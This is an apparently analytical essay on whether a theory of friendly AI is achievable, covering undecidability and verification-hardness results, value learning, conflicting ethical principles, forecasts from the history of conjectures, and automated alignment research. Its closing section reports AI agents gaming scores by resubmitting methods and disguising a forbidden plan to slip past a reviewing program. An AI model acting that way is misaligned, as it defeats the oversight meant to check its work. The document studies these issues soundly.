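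A particular case can still be extremely hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers". Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before stopping. No program can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the answer only up to four states. An online group of volunteers proved the five-state case in 2024. The best six-state machine they knew of writes more than 10^18267 marks, and the other candidates may be impossible for anyone to analyse. Undecidability means that no single method will settle all such cases, but researchers can't use it to work out which cases they can settle.

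Melo and colleagues conclude in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the journal version of their preprint, that safety should come from a system's design. Designers can build infinitely many systems that provably satisfy the judge by starting with components that provably satisfy it and combining them only in ways that preserve this property. The simplest design is a filter, in which the judge checks each output before release and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless stock one. This guarantee holds even if no one understands the AI behind the filter.

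The filter has three requirements, and each is hard to meet for a superintelligence. First, someone has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. Second, the filter needs a harmless stock output for every situation, but doing nothing is not harmless when a system is halfway through landing an aircraft. Third, the AI has to finish its calculation so that the judge has something to examine. A language model with a limit on the length of its answers always finishes, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time, but this is weaker because the agent can still keep running.

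They argue that if a system always halts, people can in principle check its alignment by computer. The check also requires a limit on the length of the input. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and do harm if T has stopped by then. This program finishes on every input, but it is harmless on all of them only if T never stops, so checking it would mean solving Turing's problem. If the input length is limited, a checker can in principle try every case. In practice there would be far too many cases, as with the brute-force search in logical induction, so designers would need a proof that covers many inputs at once.

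Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty. This engineering claim is too strong. Engineers have proved that certain operating systems keep programs out of one another's memory, although those systems can run any program. So a system can be general in what it computes and still be provably limited in one respect. For friendly AI, however, the limit would have to be on harm to people, which is much harder to define than access to memory.

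### The cost of checking

Some questions have a method that always gives the answer but takes too long to be useful. Großmann's 2026 preprint, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects several results of this type. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Bergsträßer and colleagues found a still harder problem in a 2026 conference paper. In an idealised transformer, the design on which language models are based, even the memory needed for a simple check can grow exponentially. Agarwal claims in a 2026 preprint that checking an alignment property over all inputs is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem for networks that pass signals in only one direction, and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

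*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, argues that checking safety is coNP-complete even when the standard allows some error. For a problem of this type, one bad input is enough to show a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that there are no bad inputs. Suppose a controller reads 300 on-off sensors and misbehaves for exactly one combination of readings. There are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, so a tester who can only try them one by one will almost certainly never find the bad one.

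Yao assumes that the type of system under test is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means no possible input leads to catastrophe. Large neural networks are roughly that flexible, so developers who train one without planning how to check it may well get a system that is hard to check. But the result describes the hardest systems of the type, and a designer can choose an easy one. For example, if a separate switch in the controller cuts the power whenever sensors 1 and 2 are both on, an engineer can prove in one line that the machine never runs in that condition, whatever the other 298 sensors read.

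Yao also argues that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This would be decisive if developers picked systems at random. But whole numbers also occupy zero length on the number line, and someone choosing deliberately can easily pick one.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), another single-author preprint, makes the most ambitious claim, that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable when the systems it checks are general enough. A sound verifier never passes an unsafe system, a complete one passes every safe system, and a tractable one works in a reasonable time. The claim is plausible, since the argument for it rests on long-established theorems, including Rice's. But builders of friendly AI can give up completeness.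 A verifier that passes only systems whose designers supply a correct proof of safety is sound, and it is tractable if the proofs are not too long. It rejects many safe systems, but that doesn't matter to builders who need only one.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting the problem to finite machines does not help, because no algorithm can list every statement that is true of all finite machines. He accepts that a verifier can check one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe.

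That conclusion goes further than the theorem. A system that can rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its outputs can keep changing its behaviour forever without producing an output that the filter forbids. Gumbau Mezquita counts such filters among the sacrifices that builders must make, so the disagreement is partly about how much a system can give up and still be called general. A system could also accept only changes it can prove safe. It would then face the problem of trusting a successor, which researchers have neither solved nor shown to be insoluble.

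### Values and behaviour

Each of these results takes the definition of harm as given. Another group of theorems concerns how anyone could arrive at that definition.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences. What people do depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and many combinations of the two lead to the same actions. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy's summary of the result, even preferring simpler explanations cannot separate the two.

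Suppose a machine sees Mira take the lift to her flat every evening and wants to help her. At least four explanations fit.

| How Mira chooses | What she values | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Taking the lift | Call the lift |
| As badly as possible | Taking the stairs | Send her to the stairs |
| By habit, whatever she values | Could be anything | Unknown |
| Well when rested, badly when tired | Taking the stairs, for her health | Encourage her to take the stairs |

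All four explanations predict the lift every evening, so the machine learns nothing from further evenings. If it initially rates the first explanation three times as likely as the fourth, it will still do so after a thousand evenings. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two explanations gave each observation, and that ratio is always 1. Watching Mira on a morning when she is rested might separate the first explanation from the fourth. No observation can separate the first from the second, because reversing both her values and her competence leaves her actions unchanged. Her answers to questions are also behaviour, so asking her does not help unless the machine assumes something about how she answers. Simplicity is a poor guide too, because the most complicated explanation, the fourth, is also the most like a real person.

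The usual reply is to add assumptions about human reasoning. People ordinarily assume that others choose fairly well most of the time, choose better when rested and informed, and usually mean what they say. These assumptions make the second explanation very unlikely, and they make the choices someone makes when rested good evidence about their other choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out a theory that extracts values from behaviour without any such assumptions, but it allows one that states them openly. That theory's guarantee would then depend on a correct account of human error, and psychologists do not yet have a complete one.

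A machine can also stay uncertain about what people want and act cautiously. In Mira's case, it might mention the stairs and leave the choice to her. This caution limits the damage from a wrong guess, but it isn't enough to determine which guess is right.

### Ethical requirements that conflict

Even a machine that knew everybody's values would have to combine them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting every condition that seems fair. Philosophers have found similar conflicts within the values of a single person. In 2018 Peter Eckersley argued that these results make it unwise to give a powerful AI an ordinary utility function.

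An example from population ethics shows the difficulty. In world A, a million people have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100. World A+ contains the same people at the same level, plus 100 million others whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. World B has the same 101 million people as A+, all at 2. Many people accept three principles:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living, at no cost to anyone else, does not make a world worse.
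- For the same group of people, a world with more total welfare, equally shared, is better.
- A huge population with lives barely worth living is not better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

The first principle implies that A+ is not worse than A. The second implies that B is better than A+, because total welfare rises from 200 million to 202 million and everyone has an equal share. If every pair of worlds has a ranking, B must then be better than A. This contradicts the third principle, so no complete ranking satisfies all three.

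To avoid the contradiction, Eckersley proposed making the machine's objectives uncertain, for instance by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In the example, all three principles hold if A is unranked against both A+ and B. But the machine then has no guidance when it has to choose between A and B, so it needs a further rule, such as leaving the choice to people.

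Großmann discusses another reply, by Gabriel and Keeling, who would align AI with principles produced by a fair process instead of with one fixed set of values. He thinks this is more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That may still be progress, since people who disagree about what a government should do often agree to settle it by a vote. Arrow's theorem means that any such process will have some unattractive feature, but not that every process is too bad to use. Coherent extrapolated volition is itself a proposal for a process. A theory of friendly AI can give up some moral intuitions, but its proponents have to say which, and other people have to accept the choice.

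### Predicting a smarter agent

In an essay written for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the argument from undecidability is too general to show that AI cannot be made safe. They argue instead from the nature of intelligence. Knowing that a system is aligned, they say, requires being able to predict what sort of outcome it will bring about, and a prediction method is useful only if it is simpler than the system. A sufficiently intelligent system could run such a method on itself, and would then know for certain whether it would choose a harmful act before deliberating about it. They hold that no intelligent agent can know this, because the only way to find out is to weigh the reasons. They conclude that no method can predict such a system's safety with certainty.

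Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not prove that self-prediction is impossible, but defend the claim as intuitively plausible. The claim seems false for properties that come from a system's structure. A chess program can be built to consider only legal moves. Its designers know for certain that its next move will be legal, and if the program could follow their proof, it would know this too. It would still have to work out which move to make. The argument therefore applies only to agents that seriously consider doing harm, and one purpose of a theory of friendly AI is to avoid building those. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that harm, unlike an illegal move, has no exact definition. That is true, but the difficulty then lies in specifying values rather than in prediction.

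They accept that the argument does not apply to merely probable predictions, since people often predict their own choices with some confidence. For probable predictions, they instead cite the "good regulator" theorem, which they take to mean that anything able to control a system must share its structure. A controller for a superintelligence would then be about as complex and dangerous as the superintelligence. But according to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal controllers, and a controller that is merely good enough need not be one of those. For example, a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without a model of the weather.

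Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that building a known goal into the system would solve the prediction problem. They call this a technological fantasy because today's training methods provide no such goal. Holtman's safety layer faces the same obstacle. The objection is serious, but it is a judgement about where the technology is heading and cannot show that the theory is impossible.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to make a related argument, that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in ways nobody can predict. Even if that is right, people could still know some limits on what an AI will do. For example, nobody could predict everything that a program behind a sound filter will output, but its users would know that it will never output what the filter forbids.

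### Großmann's case against a final solution

Großmann combines many of these results to argue against the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and for all. He opposes the view, held by MIRI and others, that AI development should stop until someone has done so. He claims that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody could guarantee that a system meets a target even if there were one, and that systems that met it could still do serious harm.

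On the first claim, Großmann adds that human values change as well as conflict, and that AI systems may help to change them. If people who live with AI agents come to accept more independent ones, the agents will have changed the standard by which people judge them. This would defeat a theory that specified human values as of one date. A theory could instead include rules for how the values it targets may change. The results by Armstrong and his DeepMind colleagues on agents that cannot manipulate their own learning are a small start on such rules.

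Großmann supports the second claim with the hardness results and the failures of current training methods. He accepts that the hardness results describe the worst case, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He thinks guaranteed safe AI only makes the guarantee depend on a world model that nobody knows how to build for an open environment. So by "not solvable" he means that general guarantees across open-ended conditions are unattainable, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests.

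Großmann also considers the reply that approximate alignment might be good enough, and answers that rare failures add up. A system that fails independently on one task in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million tasks. If people give it ten million tasks a day, they should expect ten failures a day. People could tolerate ten bad answers a day, but not a single failure that made them lose control permanently. An approximate theory is therefore enough only if its failures are recoverable, a condition on which Yudkowsky and his early critics disagreed.

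The third claim concerns groups of systems. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents did, but followed the ethical principles less well. He grants that no such study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The claim still matters to anyone who expects many superintelligences, because a proof about one would not automatically extend to the group. A complete theory would have to cover their interactions or explain why there will be only one superintelligence.

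### What the proofs exclude

The theorems rule out a program that correctly judges every AI presented to it, a method of learning human values from behaviour without assumptions about how people think, and a complete ranking of outcomes that satisfies every common moral principle. If "a theory of friendly AI" means any of these, it is impossible and not worth attempting. The limits of any world model, rather than a theorem, also rule out an unconditional guarantee about the real world.

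The theorems do not rule out a theory for one kind of system, designed together with a proof that it serves a stated conception of human good under stated assumptions about people, hardware and the world. Such a theory could be complete in the sense used here, which requires an answer to every part of the problem but not one that covers every possible AI. None of the proofs shows how long such a theory would take to find. A theory pessimist therefore needs separate evidence about how hard the problem is and how much time remains.

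The proofs do make the theory harder to implement. Developers now train a very large network first and test it afterwards, so they start with the kind of system for which the hardness results are most discouraging. To use the theory that remains possible, they would have to build systems differently, or theorists would have to find a training method that produces a proof along with the network.

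## What does the history of hard theoretical problems predict?

One way to estimate how long it would take to find a theory of friendly AI is to look at how long other hard theoretical problems have taken. Forecasters call this the outside view. They predict from how often similar undertakings have succeeded, rather than from the details of the case at hand, which is the inside view. The difficulty is deciding which undertakings are similar.

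### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematicians have unusually good records of how long hard problems take to solve. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone suspects is true but nobody has proved, and we usually know when it was proposed and, if it has been settled, when that happened. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people proposed and settled them, and it updated the list in 2020.

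Some of these conjectures are still open, and leaving them out would make the problems look easier than they are. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Suppose mathematicians settled one conjecture after 20 years and another after 60, while a third is still open after 40 years and a fourth after 100. Averaging the two settled cases gives 40 years. The estimator instead takes the share of conjectures that remained open at each settlement, counting only those known to have lasted until then, and multiplies the shares together. At 20 years, three out of four remained open. At 60 years, the share is one out of two, because the third conjecture has been open for only 40 years and is no longer counted. The estimated chance of staying open for more than 60 years is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%.

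The resulting curve closely fits an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100 in her summary. On this curve, mathematicians settle half of the open conjectures every 117 years, no matter how long they have been open.

Bergal warns that the sample contains only conjectures that people remember. Solved ones may be more memorable, which would make the half-life look too short. But conjectures also become famous for being hard, which would make it look too long. It is unclear which effect is larger.

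Hisano and Sornette (2012) had already tried a similar fit in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They could not reject a constant proof rate of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. But they thought the data were too poor to support a meaningful conclusion, mainly because the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, which hides the true distribution. Far fewer people could work on a conjecture in 1750 than in 1950.

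The wait for a proof also varies widely between problems. In 1949 André Weil proposed several conjectures about counting the solutions of equations, and Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1973. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) gives those dates in a table that also lists waits of 61 years for the Mordell conjecture and 98 for the Poincaré conjecture. The hardest of Weil's conjectures is related to the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is still open.

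### From a half-life to a forecast

If a problem has a half-life of H years, the chance that someone solves it within t years is

P = 1 − 2^(−t/H).

With H = 117 years, a single problem has a chance of 1 − 2^(−74/117), or about 35%, of being solved in the 74 years between 2026 and 2100. A theory of friendly AI requires solving five problems, which are the four parts described in section 1 and the task of making the result efficient enough to run. If the five are independent, the chance of solving them all is the fifth power of that chance, or about 0.6%. If either all five are solved or none are, it stays at 35%.

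The effective deadline may also be much earlier than 2100. The table shows the answer if superintelligence is ten years away, and how much it changes with Hisano and Sornette's rate.

| | Half-life of 117 years | Half-life of 69 years |
|---|---|---|
| One part by 2100 | 35% | 52% |
| Five independent parts by 2100 | 0.6% | 4% |
| One part within ten years | 6% | 10% |
| Five independent parts within ten years | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 130,000 |

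The choice of half-life matters much less than the deadline and the way the parts depend on one another.

### What the model leaves out

The parts are probably related but distinct problems. Logical induction, for example, helped with both uncertainty about mathematics and a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs. More importantly, nobody knows how hard this kind of problem is, and that uncertainty affects all the parts. Suppose the five parts are equally likely to be all moderately hard, each with a 65% chance of solution by 2100, or all extremely hard, each with a 5% chance. Each part still has a 35% chance on average, but the chance of solving all five is now about 6%, about ten times what it would be if the parts were independent. But five separate solutions may not fit together, as Holtman's safety layer and logical inductors do not.

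The model also assumes constant effort. If effort grows by 2% a year and the rate of solving problems rises in proportion, the 74 years to 2100 equal 168 years at today's rate, and the chance for one part rises from 35% to 63%. Over ten years, the same growth adds only one year of work at today's rate, so raising the chance much by a near deadline would require a sudden jump in effort. Ten years at ten times the effort would equal a century at today's rate, with a 45% chance for each part. AI systems might supply such a jump, since they have begun to settle open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. But some work has to be done in sequence, and extra workers do not shorten that work proportionately.

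The forecast is also too optimistic because it counts the time to solve a conjecture only from when someone states it precisely, and nobody has yet stated precisely what it would mean to specify human values correctly. If finding the right statement takes as long on average as solving it afterwards, each step has a half-life of 117 years. The chance of completing both is then about 7% by 2100 and about 0.2% within ten years.

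Finally, disproving a conjecture counts as a success for mathematicians, just as proving it does, because either one settles the question. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a counterexample found by AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. A proof that some approach to friendly AI cannot work would also be useful, but developers could not build anything from it.

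### Wei Dai and the record of philosophy

If the missing parts of the theory are philosophical, comparing them to conjectures makes the theory look easier to complete than it is. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, made this point against MIRI in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). He was responding to Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, who expected a well-run friendly AI team to adopt very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe.

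Wei Dai argued that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have fully solved virtually none of their significant problems, in the sense of agreeing that some answer is the last word. A design for a friendly AI contains many philosophical assumptions, some of them unstated, and a superintelligence may fix them permanently, whether or not they are right. If philosophy's record shows that a team cannot reach the necessary standard of proof, it makes little sense to plan on reaching it. Yudkowsky himself had written that the outside view wins where problems are causally similar, optimism is common and unforeseen trouble is frequent, and Wei Dai thought that this described philosophy well.

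One commenter replied that philosophy's record looks bad only because solved problems leave the field. Physics was once "natural philosophy", and people stopped calling its questions philosophical when they learned how to answer them. The discussion then turned to a passage in which the philosopher David Chalmers considered a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers on 30 important questions. Excluding the undecided, opinion typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers saw that this might prove little, because physicists also disagree about their current big questions. A fair test would take philosophers' big questions from 1611, 1711 and so on, and check how many now have agreed answers. He predicted that philosophy would do much worse than the sciences on this test, but nobody had run it.

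Wei Dai observed, without relying on the survey, that the problems which left philosophy were generally those where people could check a proposed solution by proof or experiment. The questions behind friendly AI do not seem checkable in this way. This distinction is more useful than the label "philosophy" because it explains why some problems get solved and others stay open. A philosopher's mistake is harder to detect than a mathematician's, which a referee usually catches, because some colleagues would disagree with the philosopher even if the argument were correct. Another objection was that nobody can tell in advance which problems will become checkable. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect the questions behind friendly AI to become checkable within any particular period.

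Yudkowsky replied that he expected the answer to a hard philosophical problem to fit on a page once someone cleared up the confusion. He thought such problems were hard in a different way from predicting the shape of a protein. Wei Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be hard to find. For example, P versus NP, which concerns whether every puzzle with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, has a one-word answer. Yudkowsky also did not consider philosophers who argue about free will comparable to himself, because their methods were so different. The only person he mentioned as comparable was Gary Drescher, who had reached the same solution to free will as he had.

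This led Wei Dai to explain that he worried most about MIRI reaching wrong answers to these problems and believing they were right. He did not mind if it tried to solve them and failed. Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff's method of prediction were among the best ideas in the field, yet their inventors had not noticed problems that others found later. Researchers with equally good ideas about friendly AI would have no obvious way to know that theirs were complete. Wei Dai has continued to work on this problem. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discusses whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy", the question of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it reliable.

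Paul Christiano objected that Wei Dai was drawing a very confident conclusion from intuition and a few unrepresentative examples. He also doubted that a good outcome depends on solving hard philosophical problems, because there are usually many ways to achieve something and they probably don't all require the same impossible step. Wei Dai could not name one problem that every design must solve, but he thought different designs would run into different hard problems. Christiano's doubt matters a great deal for whether superintelligence can turn out well, but less for whether a complete theory will exist, since such a theory has to say what the system should aim at.

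### Yudkowsky, Shulman and base rates

A few weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had defended attempts that the outside view seems to rule out. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a LessWrong discussion, someone asked why MIRI was optimistic. Yudkowsky answered that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. He argued that people would expect a few workshops and salaries to produce progress on an ordinary neglected question in mathematics, and that a question does not become harder because the world depends on it. A commenter, Furcas, replied that he doubted MIRI would succeed, not that it would make progress, because getting 80% of the way there is no help if everyone dies first.

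Yudkowsky then said that he did not know how to estimate such probabilities. He argued that any rule that ruled out saving the world would, if applied evenly, also have ruled out Google, Apple and some of his own achievements, such as writing a hugely popular Harry Potter fan fiction and using it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought people should keep attacking the hardest part of a problem and watch for opportunities, instead of asking which group of failures they belonged to.

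Shulman answered that the outside view does distinguish between people. A forecaster can start from the success rate of new companies, then adjust for the founders' experience, their past results and the judgement of leading investors. He thought this would have given Apple a moderate chance of doing well and a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of becoming enormous. Google's founders already had a commercially valuable algorithm when they committed themselves. Yudkowsky had also chosen both examples after the companies succeeded. Overconfidence is common among founders who fail too, so it cannot be what separates them from those who succeed.

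Shulman applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's record, which included abandoned software projects as well as the fan fiction. He agreed that each success should raise people's opinion of Yudkowsky's abilities, but thought it should raise their expectations mainly for tasks of similar difficulty. A small team faced a much harder task, since it had to make several basic discoveries and combine them before the rest of the world built a powerful AI. He wrote that even the productivity of Einstein or von Neumann would not make success likely.

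Yudkowsky challenged Shulman to name an achievement that would change his mind. Shulman named two advances in AI as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, which let programs reason about cause and effect. Yudkowsky thought this demanded too much, and that a team should not publish such advances anyway because they would help others build dangerous systems. MIRI has not publicly met the test. Its best candidate is probably logical induction. MIRI is unlikely to have met the test in secret, since it admitted in 2020 that its main unpublished project had largely failed.

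Shulman's argument in this exchange about how to form expectations is stronger than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky is right that a vague appeal to past failures can discourage almost any ambitious project, but the solution is to use a more detailed base rate. However, their dispute was about one organisation, and the chance that anybody succeeds can be much higher than any one team's chance. Shulman noted that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one. If 30 independent teams each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. This helps only if there are many teams with different approaches, and in 2013 there were very few.

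Another commenter argued that people usually get something to work before they can prove that it works. For example, the world's economy depends on encryption that nobody has proved secure. Similarly, Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of a theory of steam engine efficiency until 1824. The atomic bomb is one exception, because its designers already understood most of the relevant physics, but the builders of today's AI systems are in a position closer to Newcomen's.

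### Nesov on theories that arrived quickly

In a discussion of *AI risk & opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a list of open strategic questions, someone said friendly AI was too hard for unaided humans to attempt. Vladimir Nesov replied that people have built very impressive theories within decades, so not seeing how to do something is only weak evidence that nobody will do it within several decades. General relativity took Einstein about eight years from his first idea in 1907, and physicists went from Planck's first quantum hypothesis to a working quantum mechanics in about 25.

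Experts' failure to see a route to a theory is weaker evidence against it when the deadline is further away. Suppose that 70 years before a successful theory, experts can see a route to it only 20% of the time, and that they think they see one 2% of the time when no theory is coming. Seeing no route then lowers a 35% chance of a theory only to about 31%. But a theory that will be finished within ten years has usually taken shape already. If experts can see a route 80% of the time at that distance, seeing none lowers a 6% chance to about 1%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast should hold for any reasonable choice of numbers.

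Nesov claimed only that success within decades has "at least low probability", and his examples do not support a stronger claim. People remember general relativity because Einstein finished it, but he also spent about 30 years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and did not find one before he died.

### Which comparison fits best

Muehlhauser, whom Wei Dai quotes, recommends using several reference classes and weighting them by relevance. For a theory of friendly AI, it makes more sense to apply each class to a different part of the problem. The record of conjectures applies to stability under self-modification and much of decision theory, where researchers can state a requirement and prove that something meets it, as they did with logical induction. The record of philosophy applies to the specification of values, where there is no agreed way to check an answer. Base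 rates for founders are mainly useful to a donor choosing between teams.

Philosophy's record may still be too pessimistic a guide to the values part of the theory. Someone building an AI needs an answer good enough to act on, and people have written workable constitutions without settling political philosophy. Wei Dai would reply that people can amend constitutions, whereas a superintelligence might make an early mistake permanent.

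It therefore seems fair to treat values as an unstated problem, with the 7% chance of being solved by 2100 calculated above, and the other four parts as conjectures of uncertain difficulty, with about a 9% chance of all being solved by then. If the two chances are independent, the chance of a complete theory by 2100 is about 0.6%. If solving the values part also solved the other four, the chance would be 7%, or 26% if research effort grew by 2% a year. The history therefore gives good reason to doubt that the theory will exist by 2100, but not to be nearly certain that it won't. The chance of a complete theory within ten years is about 0.2%, even on the generous assumption that everything else follows from the values part, and raising it to 12% would take a tenfold increase in the pace of research.

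## Could AI systems work out the theory?

The forecasts in the previous section assume that people do the research. The strongest reason to doubt them is that AI systems could think faster than people and run in many copies. In the forum debates of 2013, one side argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety within 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should manage it in under a month. At that speed, each system would do 100 years of thinking in a month, so 100 systems would do 10,000 years of work, compared with 2,500 for 50 people working for 50 years.

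In the half-life model, even a much smaller speed-up has a large effect. If research goes ten times as fast, the 74 years to 2100 will produce as much research as 740 years at today's rate. The chance of solving one part of the theory rises from 35% to 1 − 2^(−740/117), or about 99%, and the chance of solving five independent parts rises from 0.6% to about 94%. But the result changes if the work on specifying human values does not speed up too.

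| What speeds up tenfold | Complete theory by 2100 | Complete theory within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| All five parts | 94% | 1.8% |
| Everything except values | 34% | 0.2% |
| Everything except values, if nobody has yet stated that problem precisely | 7% | 1 in 15,000 |

Even if AI systems solved the other four parts, the chance of a complete theory by 2100 could not exceed the chance of solving the values part, which is 35% if that problem counts as stated and 7% if it doesn't. So it matters a lot which kinds of research AI systems can do.

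### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured when it made the announcement. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale to align more capable systems step by step.

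The team first had to align the automated researcher. The team planned to use AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI added that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the solution worked.

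Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team had so little time that its history is poor evidence about whether the plan could have worked, though it suggests that a company may stop supporting such a plan before anyone finds out.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sets out a broader goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and claims to have already built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The 2028 goal covers AI research in general, so meeting it would speed up work on more powerful systems as well as on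 safety.

### Mathematics

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

Astra has also produced new results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an early version's work on ten open problems, in fields from geometry to cryptography. People used the model to write up the arguments, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this as the price per problem and noted that OpenAI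 had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

Scientific American reports that, according to mathematicians who read the proofs, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had announced that no one had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the result is new and whether the definitions capture what they meant.

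On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web reports that many come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Finding any errors will take a lot of expert time. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI's February publication of its attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

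A tenfold speed-up therefore seems plausible for any part of the theory that someone has already stated as a mathematical problem, such as finding a faster algorithm for an infra-Bayesian learner. The long waits in the record of conjectures were for solutions by human mathematicians, so they may no longer be a good guide to how long such problems will take. But OpenAI chose which successes to publish, so the published ones do not show how often a model would solve the specific problem a theorist needed solved.

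### Repairing failures that have a score

AI agents can also do useful experimental work on alignment when a program can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to repair ten common faults in language models, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Each fault was assigned to a team of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, apply it to a small language model for about half an hour, look at the scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

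The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a result from 60% to 80% counted as 50%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent had to improve on every test to score above zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

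For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's result on a further test that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for larger trials worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The difference in price is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

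Another trial came closer to what OpenAI had planned in 2023. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% in an audit that covered only the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 chose the data.

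The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

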